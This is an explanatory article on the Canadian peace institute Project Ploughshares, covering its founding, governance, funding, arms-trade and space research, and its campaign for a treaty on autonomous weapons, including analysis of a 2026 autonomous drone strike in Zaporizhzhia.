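# Project Ploughshares and its work on autonomous weapons and military AI

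## What Project Ploughshares is and who runs it

Project Ploughshares is a Canadian peace research institute. It belongs to The Canadian Council of Churches, a national body with 26 member churches, and is based at Conrad Grebel University College, a Mennonite college on the University of Waterloo campus in Ontario. Ernie Regehr and Murray Thomson founded it in 1976. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists five programs: nuclear weapons, the arms trade, security in outer space, emerging technology and AI, and climate and security. The staff collect data on weapons, publish their analysis, and use both to lobby governments, especially Canada's. The name comes from the Book of Isaiah, where nations beat their swords into ploughshares. The Ploughshares Fund, an American grant-making foundation, is a separate organisation.

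A few terms recur throughout this work. Disarmament means getting rid of weapons, whether a whole class of them or part of a state's stock. Under arms control, states keep their weapons but accept limits on how many they hold, how they use them or to whom they sell them. An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. A middle power is a state with limited military strength but some influence over international rules, such as Canada or the Netherlands. Branka Marijan, the institute's senior researcher on military AI, acknowledges in *Canada's Moon Moment*, the summer 2026 issue of the institute's quarterly journal, The Ploughshares Monitor, that "middle power"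 is a loose term that groups Canada with Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

### The founding

Regehr spent part of the early 1970s in southern Africa, working for the Mennonite Central Committee, a relief and development agency. He saw newly independent states give priority to modern armed forces, often at the expense of schools, health care and jobs. He concluded that tanks and jet fighters "were not going to deliver human security". Back in Canada, he proposed to research how militarism, particularly the international arms trade, held back development in poor countries. Thomson, who then ran the Canadian volunteer agency CUSO, replied with comments and seed money. According to Project Ploughshares, the result was a project meant to last six months.

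The two men worked from Grebel, which was then launching Canada's first peace and conflict studies program. The Canadian Council of Churches gave the project an institutional home, but sources disagree about when. The institute and the Council's *Project Ploughshares* page date the adoption to 1977. The notes to the Council's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) place the decision to sponsor the project in 1976, and Conrad Grebel University College also gives that year. A committee decision late in 1976 that took effect the following year would fit both versions.

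The Council took on a program of study and education about Canadian defence and disarmament policy, a broader subject than Regehr's original question. Over the 1970s and 80s, 63 local chapters formed across Canada, which the exhibition in Conrad Grebel University College's *Celebrating 50 years of Turning Swords Into Ploughshares* (2026) marks on a map. The chapters organised themselves and used the institute's research to teach and campaign in their own towns.

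### Who decides what

Project Ploughshares is a division of the Council and has no separate legal existence, although its *About Us* describes the institute as independent. The Council bears final responsibility and liability for it, and the Council's Governing Board approves a single set of accounts covering both. Ploughshares' director of operations and the Council's general secretary sign the accounts.

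According to its *About Us* page, the Canadian Council of Churches has delegated the job of governing Ploughshares to the churches and church agencies that agree to sponsor it. Eight of the ten sponsors are the Anglican, United, Presbyterian, Evangelical Lutheran and Christian Reformed churches, the Quakers, the Canadian Unitarian Council and Community of Christ. The other two are agencies, Mennonite Central Committee Canada and the Catholic body Development and Peace – Caritas Canada.

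A church can sponsor Ploughshares without belonging to the Council. Community of Christ does so, as its representative John Nichols explains in *Project Ploughshares and Community of Christ*.

The sponsors act through the Management Committee, the institute's board. In 2024 it had ten members, eight from sponsoring bodies and two at large. It meets four times a year, sets the director's priorities, oversees the search for a new director, and answers to the Council. Colin Read of the Canadian Unitarian Council chairs the committee in 2026.

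The institute also takes shared principles from its sponsors, who hold that war can be avoided, that no circumstances justify the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and that states should keep the use of force to a minimum. This is not strict pacifism, because it allows some force. But it does give the institute a presumption against any new weapon, which is relevant when reading its research.

For a long time, Grebel mostly gave Ploughshares space and a community to work alongside. Ploughshares staff have taught courses in the college's peace and conflict program and taken its students as interns. In 2014 the institute returned to the college when it joined the newly opened Kindred Credit Union Centre for Peace Advancement, whose other tenants include academics, graduate students and start-ups with a peace-building purpose. Since January 2026 the director has also come from Grebel.

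### The change of leadership

Cesar Jaramillo left on June 1, 2025, after ten years as executive director. Project Ploughshares announced that a transitional Leadership Group would take over while a search committee looked for a permanent successor. Paul Heidebrecht became the temporary successor on January 1, 2026, under a two-year agreement between the Council and Grebel. The college seconds him to Ploughshares half-time, and he spends the other half running the Centre for Peace Advancement, which he has led since it opened.

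Under the same agreement Grebel helps with fundraising, goes on providing offices and gains representation on the Management Committee. A donor whom the college does not name pays for all of this, including Heidebrecht's secondment, and the same grant gives Ploughshares some extra money. Separately, the lease on the institute's offices runs to August 2029 at about $2,166 a month before tax, and the college has waived the rent from August 2025 to December 2027, which is also when the two years run out. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.)

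Heidebrecht trained as a mechanical engineer, earned a doctorate in religious studies and ran the Ottawa advocacy office of Mennonite Central Committee Canada for five years. In an interview for *Canada in the Crosswinds*, the spring 2026 issue of The Ploughshares Monitor, he said that leading Ploughshares is ordinarily more than a half-time job. He therefore stays out of the research and concentrates on partners, finances, governance and the staff team.

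That leaves the content of the work to a very small group. The summer 2026 Monitor lists seven staff, including Heidebrecht, and one research assistant. The spring issue listed six staff and two assistants. In 2024, after an early departure, there were nine staff, along with eight research fellows and assistants. Three of the current seven are senior researchers. Kelsey Gallagher covers the arms trade, Jessica West covers outer space and writes on nuclear weapons, and Marijan covers emerging technology. Colleagues and assistants contribute to the institute's work on AI in war, but it depends heavily on Marijan.

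### Who pays

The Canadian Council of Churches accounts for Ploughshares in its own column, which makes the finances fairly easy to follow.

| Canadian dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 555,652 | 626,661 |
| Government grants | 109,322 | 122,071 |
| Program grants | 45,324 | 82,450 |
| Sponsors' contributions | 23,230 | 24,230 |
| Investment and other income | 19,630 | 2,588 |
| Total revenue | 753,158 | 858,000 |
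| Expenses | 1,046,366 | 906,787 |
| Deficit | 293,208 | 48,787 |

Donations make up nearly three-quarters of revenue. The institute counted about 1,700 active donors in 2024, including one anonymous donor who gave $50,000 or more. The sponsors that govern the institute contribute less than 3 percent in that role. Churches give more than this figure suggests, because several sponsors also appear on the list of donors, as do congregations and religious orders. In its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027, which the Canadian Council of Churches publishes, the institute said that church support was shrinking and that the federal government's waning interest in policy dialogue had closed off much of its project funding.

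The Simons Foundation Canada, a private foundation in Vancouver, appears to have given Project Ploughshares between $10,000 and $49,999 in 2024. The Monitor thanked the foundation by name in spring 2026 but not in summer. It is unclear whether the foundation had stopped giving or only the page had changed.

At the end of 2025 Ploughshares held $195,452, only enough for a little over two and a half months at that year's rate of spending. The Management Committee had set up a Future Fund in 1991 to provide a steady income, but the institute moved the last $250,262 of it into the operating budget in 2024. The deficit narrowed in 2025 because revenue rose by about $105,000 and spending fell by about $140,000, mostly in salaries. In Project Ploughshares' *Building support for the next 50 years* (2026), Heidebrecht announced that he had taken on a fundraising consultant, Fred W. Martin, who had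 recently retired as Grebel's director of advancement.

The federal money that bears most directly on AI comes from the Department of National Defence. National Defence's *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)* program pays outside experts for research, events and advice on defence policy. Federal records show at least four MINDS grants to Ploughshares, worth $182,240 together:

- National Defence's *MOSAIC* grant of August 2019 provided $38,000 for policy discussions in Vancouver, Ottawa, Montreal and Halifax.
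- National Defence's *Emerging Technologies and the Next Great Power Confrontation* grant, $48,000 in May 2022, supported research on technology in great-power competition over the next ten to twenty years.
- National Defence's *Canada's Leadership in a Complex World* grant, $47,090 in December 2024, was for a roundtable on how Canada and its allies could govern AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing.
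- National Defence's *Security, Environment, and Public Awareness* grant, $49,150 in August 2025, was for a threat analysis and a simulation workshop on the environment and "grey zone" conflict, meaning hostile acts short of open war.

MINDS also supports a research project on Canada as a middle power, which includes Marijan's summer 2026 article on military AI. So a defence ministry pays for some of what the institute publishes about AI in war. The sums are small. The two most recent grants both ran during 2025, and they would come to 11 percent of revenue even if all the money counted towards that year. The Monitor has also had small federal grants. Canadian Heritage's *Grants and Contributions* records show $15,087 for it in 2016, and the department gave it another $17,010 in 2017.

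### Does the federal money compromise it?

The Coalition to Oppose the Arms Trade, another Canadian campaign group, objects to Project Ploughshares' government funding. On its site, Richard Sanders (2013) argued in *Project Ploughshares and the myth of Canada's noninvolvement in the Iraq War* that the country's largest peace group depended on the departments it ought to be criticising. He counted at least $1.3 million in federal funding between 2005 and 2011, including about $570,000 from the Canadian International Development Agency and $725,008 from the foreign affairs department, which approves Canada's arms exports. National Defence had also paid for interns.

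Sanders cited the 2003 Iraq war as evidence that the money mattered. He credited Ploughshares with campaigning hard against the invasion and gathering 40,000 endorsements. But the institute later listed influencing Canada's decision not to take part among its achievements. Sanders pointed out that Canadian warships, aircraft and hundreds of military personnel were supporting the American operation, while Canadian firms kept supplying weapons and components to the United States. Regehr mentioned none of this when he wrote to Prime Minister Jean Chrétien that April, and the institute never named Canada among the parties to the war in its annual report on armed conflicts.

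If Sanders is right about the deployments, the institute considerably overstated its success. His argument about money is weaker. His funding figures begin in 2005, two years after the letter. Over seven years they average about $186,000 a year, or about 13 percent of the $1.4 million income he reports for 2010. That share is close to the government's share in 2025. Regehr had also asked the prime minister for a decision and got most of what he asked for, so he may simply have written to thank him.

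The institute's publications since then suggest that defence funding has not silenced it. In the summer 2026 issue in which Marijan acknowledges the defence department's support, Gallagher attacks the government's new Defence Industrial Strategy for seeking a 50 percent increase in arms exports without stronger oversight. Gallagher considers the weakest point to be trade with the United States, which Sanders had accused Ploughshares of overlooking. In 2024, by its own account, the institute led a joint campaign to end arms sales to Israel, and more than 60 organisations endorsed the resulting statement to the prime minister and foreign minister. National Defence approved a grant that December and another the following August, so the institute does not seem to have lost its funding because of its criticism.

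Grants can also shape research less visibly. National Defence awards MINDS money for work on defence policy challenges, and a small institute running a deficit has a strong reason to study subjects that attract funding. Ploughshares has one senior researcher on emerging technology, so a $50,000 grant might well determine what she works on for much of a year. Any such influence would affect the choice of subjects more than the conclusions, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect than a paragraph missing from a letter to the prime minister.

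## How it studies nuclear weapons, arms sales and space

Project Ploughshares works almost entirely from public material, such as trade statistics, government contracts, treaty records and, more recently, video from war zones. Its staff collect this material for years and check sources against each other. The arms trade program relies most on data, while the nuclear program has always leaned towards advocacy. The space program began with an annual survey and now mostly produces policy analysis.

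### Nuclear weapons

Much of the early nuclear work was public campaigning. According to the timeline in Project Ploughshares' *Nuclear Disarmament*, its staff toured Canada in 1978, before the UN's first special session on disarmament, and local groups formed as a result. In the 1980s the staff supplied research to "Refuse the Cruise", a campaign against American cruise missile tests in Canada. Jennifer Wiebe, in *Swords into Ploughshares*, also credits the institute with getting Canadians to send two million postcards to members of Parliament. She ran the Ottawa office of Mennonite Central Committee Canada, one of the institute's sponsors, so her account is sympathetic.

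Canada has no nuclear weapons, but in 1986 the Monitor reported that Canadian companies were building components for other countries' weapons. The institute calls the article ground-breaking and says it prompted new scrutiny and debate, but does not name any company or any policy change that followed. According to Wiebe, the institute set up a database of Canadian military production and exports the same year, so the article and the database may well have come out of the same research.

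The World Court Project was an international campaign to bring nuclear weapons before the International Court of Justice in The Hague. Private groups cannot put a question to the Court, so the campaigners lobbied governments to do it through the UN General Assembly. Ploughshares was a sponsor and administered a fund, created by Alan and Joy Phillips in 1991, that supported the project. Ploughshares now says it helped secure an opinion that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "generally illegal".

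In July 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. The judges added that they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. This is a large exception, since nuclear-armed states give a similar justification for having the weapons at all. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph, and the Court's president settled it with his casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they wanted no exception, so support for general illegality was broader than the vote count. The opinion is only advisory. Campaigners arguably got more from another paragraph, in which the judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion.

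Ploughshares also belongs to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The campaign is a coalition of several hundred organisations, so membership is little evidence of what each one contributed. Ploughshares had less success in Canada, which, as Wiebe notes, stayed away from the treaty negotiations. In 2024 the institute was still pressing Canada to join the treaty.

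Regehr of Project Ploughshares regularly advised Canadian delegations at meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s. From 2002 to 2012, the institute tracked those meetings and reported on whether governments were keeping their disarmament promises.

### Arms sales

Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, publishes an annual report on military exports, but it is hard to use. Officials sort the exports into 22 categories so broad that a reader often cannot tell what a country bought. They appear to count some goods twice when the goods fit two categories. The report omits most sales to the United States, Canada's biggest customer, because they need no case-by-case permit.

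To fill the gap in data on sales to the United States, Ploughshares files an access-to-information request every year with the Canadian Commercial Corporation, the federal body that handles Canadian military sales to the US government worth more than US$350,000. Kelsey Gallagher, the arms trade researcher, used the corporation's contracts to rank suppliers for the spring 2026 issue of the Monitor. The contracts came to a record $2.07 billion in the year to March 2025, up 91 percent from the year before. A General Dynamics factory in Valleyfield, Quebec, which makes propellant for artillery shells, accounted for $745 million of that. The figures may change because many of the awards belong to multi-year contracts that the parties can amend later. The figures also exclude part of the trade. In the summer 2026 issue, Gallagher cites industry figures that put military exports to the United States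 as high as $4.4 billion in 2022.

The institute uses customs codes to track exports to other countries. The Harmonized System, an international classification, gives every type of traded good a code, and Statistics Canada publishes the monthly value of exports to each country under each code. Tanks and armoured vehicles have their own code, so they are easy to follow, but many other military products share a code with civilian goods, so researchers need a second source for those.

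### Following a targeting sensor to Türkiye

In *Killer Optics*, Gallagher (2020) combined these methods to study L3Harris Wescam, an Ontario company that makes camera turrets for aircraft. Its MX-15D model includes a laser designator, which marks a target so a guided bomb or missile can home in on it. The Turkish manufacturer Baykar, whose Bayraktar TB2 was Türkiye's main armed drone, listed Wescam as its only sensor supplier.

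Gallagher first had to work out how much Wescam was selling. Canada's military exports to Türkiye had risen from $4.2 million in 2016 to $152.4 million in 2019, but the official categories did not reveal Wescam's share. The two categories that might include its sensors totalled $177 million for 2019, almost $25 million more than all military exports to Türkiye that year.

So he turned to the customs data. Statistics Canada staff gave the institute a list of codes that might cover the sensors. The Canadian Commercial Corporation's records showed Wescam selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment a year to the United States, and only code 901380, for optical devices and instruments, had enough exports to include sales on that scale. Exports to Türkiye under this code had grown in step with military exports. They then fell from $7–15 million a month to almost nothing after October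 2019, when Canada stopped issuing new permits because Türkiye had invaded northern Syria.

The code is still an imperfect measure. It showed $358 million in exports to the United States in 2018, while the contract records showed only $148 million from Wescam. Gallagher suspected that civilian optical goods made up the difference, and expected them to matter much less in Canada's smaller trade with Türkiye. The fall in late 2019 supports this view, because a freeze on arms permits is unlikely to have made sales of civilian instruments collapse. But his totals are best read as upper limits. The institute puts the value of sensors exported to Türkiye between 2017 and early 2020 at up to $301 million.

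Gallagher used videos of air strikes that the Turkish government posts online to study what Türkiye did with the sensors, which trade data could not show. A drone operator's screen carries an overlay of text and symbols, including the date, the angle of the camera, and the positions of the aircraft and the target, and Wescam has its own layout for it. Gallagher compared the Turkish videos with one from the company's media library, in which a California sheriff's office used a Wescam camera to monitor social distancing in March 2020. The Turkish authorities had often blurred the overlay, but the blurred patches matched Wescam's overlay in size and position. He used this method to link a Wescam sensor to the killing of İsmail Özden, a senior member of the Kurdish armed group PKK, in Iraq in August 2018.

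He also collected photographs of drones shot down in Syria and Libya that showed the turret in the wreckage. In *The making of Killer Optics*, a 2020 interview in The Ploughshares Monitor, he said there was no certain way to authenticate such pictures. He looks for several photographs of the same wreck, from different sources and angles, and checks that the damage is consistent.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which Canada joined in 2019, requires a government to refuse an export if there is an overriding risk of serious violations of the laws of war. Canadian law words this test as "substantial risk". Gallagher cited evidence that Turkish drones relied on Wescam, along with human rights monitors' reports of unlawful Turkish air strikes, and argued that the risk was plain. This evidence does not prove that a particular strike was illegal, but his case did not depend on such proof. The Turkish embassy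 in Ottawa called the allegations "completely false", according to Radio Canada International's *Canadian NGO calls for halt of exports of military drone sensor* (2020).

### What Ottawa did

Ploughshares published the report on September 22, 2020. Five days later war broke out over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated enclave in Azerbaijan, and evidence soon emerged that Azerbaijan was flying TB2s with Wescam sensors. Canada suspended the relevant permits on October 5. Foreign minister Marc Garneau cancelled them on April 12, 2021. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement from Minister Garneau to announce the cancellation of export permits* (2021), he said officials had found credible evidence of Canadian technology in the war, contrary to Türkiye's assurances. The cancellation covered 29 permits, according to *Assessing Risk, Preventing Diversion and Increasing Transparency*, by the House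 of Commons Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Development.

The government accepted much of Gallagher's evidence but rejected his legal conclusion. In Global Affairs Canada's *Final report* on the permits, officials judged that Türkiye had most likely also used drones with Canadian sensors in Syria and Libya. But they found no substantial risk of serious violations, interpreting "substantial" to usually mean that harm is more likely than not. They also would not confirm that Türkiye had diverted the sensors, partly because the treaty's article on diversion does not cover components. Michael Byers, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, told the House of Commons committee that officials had looked at too small an area and too short a time. They had approved the sensors for use in one part of Syria, although a drone can fly thousands of kilometres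 and its owner may keep it for a decade.

Gallagher told the Monitor that the war was "really the only reason" the government acted, and gave much of the credit to pressure from Armenian Canadians. Before the war, he had heard nothing from Global Affairs, and on September 2 the ministry advised the minister to approve more permits, having seen "no indications" that Türkiye had broken its word. His report had already made detailed evidence public by the time the war began. The committee cited the report and heard Gallagher as a witness, and Global Affairs discussed it in its review, though officials had not verified his photographs from Libya.

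Gallagher later overstated the effect of Canada's decision in April 2020 to allow exceptions to its 2019 freeze. He wrote in Project Ploughshares' *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2025) that without this change the sensors would almost certainly not have reached Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenian officials published a picture of a serial number from one wreck, and Wescam told Global Affairs Canada that it had delivered that unit in September 2020 under a permit from September 2019. The freeze applied only to new permits, so that sensor would have left Canada even if the freeze had stayed fully in force.

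The restrictions ended on January 29, 2024. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters No. 1108* (2024), officials went back to judging each application on its merits. When the Turkish state is the final user, its government must now declare whether it will pass the goods to a non-NATO country other than Ukraine, even as part of a finished weapon. This solves the problem of components if Türkiye keeps its promise. Gallagher doubts that it will, and describes the decision as made in exchange for Türkiye's vote to let Sweden into NATO. The notice gives no reason, but the timing fits, because the Turkish parliament had approved Sweden's membership six days earlier.

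Exports under the same customs code soon rose again. Project Ploughshares estimates that Canada sent Türkiye up to $123 million worth of sensors between June 2024 and March 2025. Gallagher has continued to follow Wescam elsewhere, and in October 2025 the institute identified the company's sensors in American air strikes on alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean.

### Space

In November 2002 Ploughshares, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and a Canadian university centre held a conference in Geneva on preventing an arms race in space. UNIDIR's *Outer Space and Global Security* records the conference. Wiebe writes that in 2003 Ploughshares initiated the Space Security Index, an annual survey of how safely and peacefully states and companies use space. The date is plausible, because the Space Security Index (2018) was the fifteenth annual edition and covered the events of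 2017. It is less clear whether Ploughshares started the project alone. By 2018 it shared governance with the Simons Foundation and universities in Canada, the United States, Australia and China. Ploughshares ran the project from Waterloo, and its researcher Jessica West was project manager and editor.

West first worked at the institute from 2006 to 2009 and returned in 2015. The Org's short biography, *Jessica West*, lists her as managing editor of the 2007–2009 and 2016–2019 editions. The sixteenth edition came out in October 2019 with help from 17 student researchers, according to the University of Waterloo's *Space Security* (2019).

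The Index defined space security broadly, as safe and lasting access to space and freedom from space-based threats. The topics of its 17 indicators therefore included anti-satellite weapons, debris, radio frequencies and solar weather. The 2018 edition named debris as the most critical challenge. The US military was then tracking some 23,000 pieces at least ten centimetres across. The researchers used open sources, and a group of experts met for two days each spring to check the draft for errors. A different outside specialist wrote an overall assessment every year. The partners wanted to give a common set of facts to governments that could not agree on what a treaty should ban.

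West's later work is more about rules. *Arms Control in Outer Space* (West and Vyse, 2022), funded by National Defence, covers the history and status of efforts to limit weapons in space. West has since written about the links between satellites and nuclear weapons. In the summer 2025 issue of the Monitor, she describes how a fault in orbit could set off a nuclear war. In her scenario, a satellite detects a possible missile launch, but radar does not confirm it. An AI system classifies the signal as an attack, attempts to call the other side fail, and one country puts its forces on alert. Its rival does the same, and a leader with minutes to decide orders a launch. West's remedies include hotlines for incidents in space, shared launch warnings, more time for leaders to decide, and keeping AI out of launch orders.

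In the summer 2026 issue of the Monitor, West discusses an older problem: the same satellite can serve peaceful and military ends. A spacecraft that approaches another may be there to repair it or to disable it. West would judge the manoeuvre by circumstances such as whether the other owner had agreed to it, how close the spacecraft came, and whether anyone had given notice. She wants Canada to press for similar expectations on the Moon, where the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans military bases but leaves much else unsettled.

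### Publications

Most of this research reaches the public through the Monitor. In the first issue, in April 1977, the staff disputed a common claim by politicians that peace had "no constituency" in Canada. By June 2026 there were 192 issues, and Conrad Grebel University College hung all their covers in its anniversary exhibition. Anyone can read the journal online, and donors of $50 or more receive it in print. The director, Paul Heidebrecht, wrote in summer 2026 that he had met avid readers among policymakers, academics, churches and donors, but gave no circulation figure.

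Staff and research assistants write most of it. The spring 2026 issue had articles on Canada's nuclear policy, AI in military command, disinformation and the Arctic, as well as the ranking of arms suppliers. The institute publishes longer studies, such as *Killer Optics*, as separate research reports. It also sends submissions to the UN, including one on autonomous weapons in 2024 and one on military AI in 2025, and produces WarTech Frontlines, a newsletter on military technology.

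From 1987 Ploughshares also published the annual Armed Conflicts Report, which counted and described the world's wars. The menu on Project Ploughshares' website no longer lists the series among its publications.

### The Iraq claim

The institute's boldest claim of influence is that it helped keep Canada out of the 2003 Iraq war. It based the claim on *Prepare for Peace in Iraq*, a statement it co-wrote, and Wiebe repeats the claim. In 2011, a CBC radio host suggested to Regehr that he had got Prime Minister Jean Chrétien to keep Canada out, and Regehr agreed.

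Sanders objects that Canadian forces supported the invasion anyway, which counts against the idea that Canada stayed out. He adds that the institute's list of parties to the war included Azerbaijan and Macedonia but omitted Canada. The statement may still have influenced Chrétien's refusal to join the invasion formally.

There is little sign that it did. Chrétien told Parliament on March 17, 2003 that Canada would not join the war without a new UN Security Council resolution. Ploughshares had urged him to refuse with or without UN approval, so he made the decision it wanted, but for a reason it did not share. Street protests also put pressure on him. Well over 100,000 people had marched against the war in Montreal on a single day that February, far more than endorsed the statement nationwide.

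## Its campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The institute's interest in autonomous weapons began with Clearpath Robotics, a company in the neighbouring city of Kitchener. Clearpath promised not to build killer robots and endorsed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wanted to ban such weapons before anyone deployed them. It was the first robotics company to do so. Its open letter is dated August 2014, although the Centre for Peace Advancement's *A time to act* (2018) places the pledge in 2013. Co-founder Ryan Gariepy acknowledged the company's continued involvement in military research, according to Vice, but wrote that autonomous weapons could "kill indiscriminately" and spread quickly.

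Ploughshares started its own work on autonomous weapons in 2015 and joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign in early 2016. This was fairly late, since the coalition dates from 2012. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) puts the coalition's size at more than 250 non-governmental organisations and academic partners, working across 70 countries.

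Branka Marijan leads the research. She has a doctorate from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo and had studied societies recovering from war, according to her staff profile, Project Ploughshares' *Branka Marijan*. In November 2018 the institute held a free public evening in Waterloo, aimed partly at people in the technology industry, where Gariepy spoke. "This just won't come from the top down," Marijan told the Centre for Peace Advancement. She thought engineers and local groups, as well as diplomats, had to put pressure on governments.

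### The case for a treaty

Marijan wants a legally binding treaty that bans weapons which work without meaningful human control. She starts from the principle that algorithms should not make decisions on human life. *5 Misconceptions about Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Marijan and Jaramillo, 2020) adds the practical argument that software does not understand context. A machine may accurately hit the wrong people because it cannot make sense of a local custom or a religious gathering. The paper compares this with "signature" drone strikes, in which the attacker picks people by their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are.

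The practical reason could weaken as the technology improves, and AI has improved a great deal since 2020. The moral objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about how many people die.

The next step in the argument is that courts can punish soldiers and commanders for crimes, even those committed under orders, but cannot punish a machine. They can hold whoever launched the weapon responsible if that person meant to hit the victims or knew the weapon would. This is harder if the person released the weapon over a wide area and the software picked a target that nobody expected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes the same point in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, which calls for rules that go beyond what an individual intended.

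Marijan also worries that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start. The usual argument, which applies equally to drones with a human pilot, is that leaders hesitate less when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Marijan and Jaramillo add an argument more specific to autonomy, that if a machine attacks by mistake, its owner will struggle to prove that nobody ordered the attack, and the other side may retaliate.

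Finally, they argue that technology is outpacing the law. They expect autonomous weapons to spread from armies to police forces, border agencies, authoritarian governments and armed groups, partly because components such as facial recognition are already on sale. They conclude that states should act before more sophisticated systems exist. This supports acting soon, but does not show that the rules have to be binding. France and Germany, for instance, preferred a set of agreed principles. The institute responds that states already have places to exchange voluntary measures but lack a legal commitment to keep humans accountable.

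### What it asks for

In May 2024, Project Ploughshares set out its demands in its *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect views on the subject. His report drew on views from 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*).

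Ploughshares proposes a treaty with two tiers, one of prohibitions and one of restrictions that depend on risk.

| Category | What falls into it | What the treaty would require |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Autonomous antipersonnel weapons; autonomy in nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction; any system that fails the control test for its category | A ban |
| High risk | Systems that affect the health and safety of civilians, including less lethal ones that can immobilise people | Demonstrable human control "in time and space" |
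| Moderate risk | No definition | Transparency about how the system works, and clear human control |
| Low risk | No definition | Clear human control, with voluntary best practices |

The 2024 proposal is more flexible than the word "ban" suggests. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" mentality in the debate, but that criticism does not really fit the proposal. The flexibility does make the proposal vague. Two of its three risk categories have no definition, so governments could argue for years about which weapons belong in them. It covers AI decision-support systems in a single sentence.

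The whole proposal depends on meaningful human control. A person must understand the situation, judge the target and be able to stop the attack. Simply approving the machine's suggestions is not enough. The Ploughshares Monitor's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons* (2020) gives an example of too little control. In a US Navy test, a network of AI systems chose the target, and the only human involved was a ship's commander whose only task was to give the order to fire. Supporters of a ban do not accept that order alone as meaningful control.

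### A drone in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone that killed them had no link to an operator. According to Meduza's summary of the evidence, *NYT* (2026), it was one of about six drones that carried cameras but had no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them. The drone that struck the city also contained terrain images for navigation and code that, investigators say, showed which kinds of target it could recognise. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that it picked its own final target there, perhaps the propane tanks.

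Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas are the most convincing detail, because nobody can steer or call off a drone that cannot receive a signal. It is less certain what the software did in the last few seconds.

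Both armies use machine vision in a different way on a large scale. The operator watches the video and chooses a target, then the software locks on and guides the drone for the final stretch. A requirement for meaningful human control would probably allow this, because someone has looked at that target at that moment and decided to attack it. The operator may not be able to stop the drone in its last seconds, but that is also true of many missiles.

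The treaty would forbid the Zaporizhzhia drone. An explosion at a petrol station obviously endangers civilians, so the drone would count as high risk, and its users could not demonstrate control in time and space. The proposed ban on antipersonnel weapons might not cover it, since the software apparently looked for propane tanks rather than people.

The two drones differ less than the phrase "killer robot" implies. A person chose the petrol station, much as a person chooses the coordinates for a cruise missile, but nobody checked who was there when the drone arrived.

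It was not the first such killing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. In 2020 Marijan and Jaramillo rightly rejected the idea that autonomous weapons were a problem for the distant future.

### The objections

Until late 2019, Canada was among the governments that considered existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sufficient. On this view, a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, so a ban adds nothing. The strike in Zaporizhzhia gives this view some support, because if the petrol station was a purely civilian site, attacking it was illegal with or without AI.

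The Monitor's 2020 article replies that current rules leave it unclear who is responsible for a machine's decision. The legal scholar Craig Martin offers a stronger reply in his 2026 *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*. Existing law requires commanders to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, weigh civilian harm against military gain, and take precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross and a growing number of legal scholars argue that weapons with little or no human supervision cannot meet these duties in all circumstances. If they are right, governments that rely on existing law have already accepted much of what a treaty would say, and would lose little by putting it in writing unless they expect to interpret the existing rules more loosely than a treaty would allow.

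Other critics doubt that states can agree on a definition. Marijan and Jaramillo point to one from the Red Cross, which covers weapons that independently select and attack targets, and say diplomats can negotiate the final wording. This definition is so broad that, read literally, it includes missile defences that fire automatically at incoming rockets, which hardly anyone wants to ban. Taylor Jones's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (2020), written for the Future of Life Institute, excludes such defences because their targets are not humans. The tiers in the 2024 submission offer another solution, since a broad definition is less of a problem if most of the weapons it covers face only restrictions, but states would still have to agree on the borders between the tiers.

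Some states and scholars think autonomy could save civilian lives. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom *Hot Air* (2017) cites, argue that a ban gives up more precise weapons to avoid dangers that may never materialise. Marijan and Jaramillo accept that technology can make weapons more precise, but reply that armies can have that precision and still keep a human in charge of selecting and attacking targets. In *Overcoming the Challenges of Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an interview with the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence think tank, Marijan adds that armies have often used precise weapons carelessly, and that precision does not make a target legitimate.

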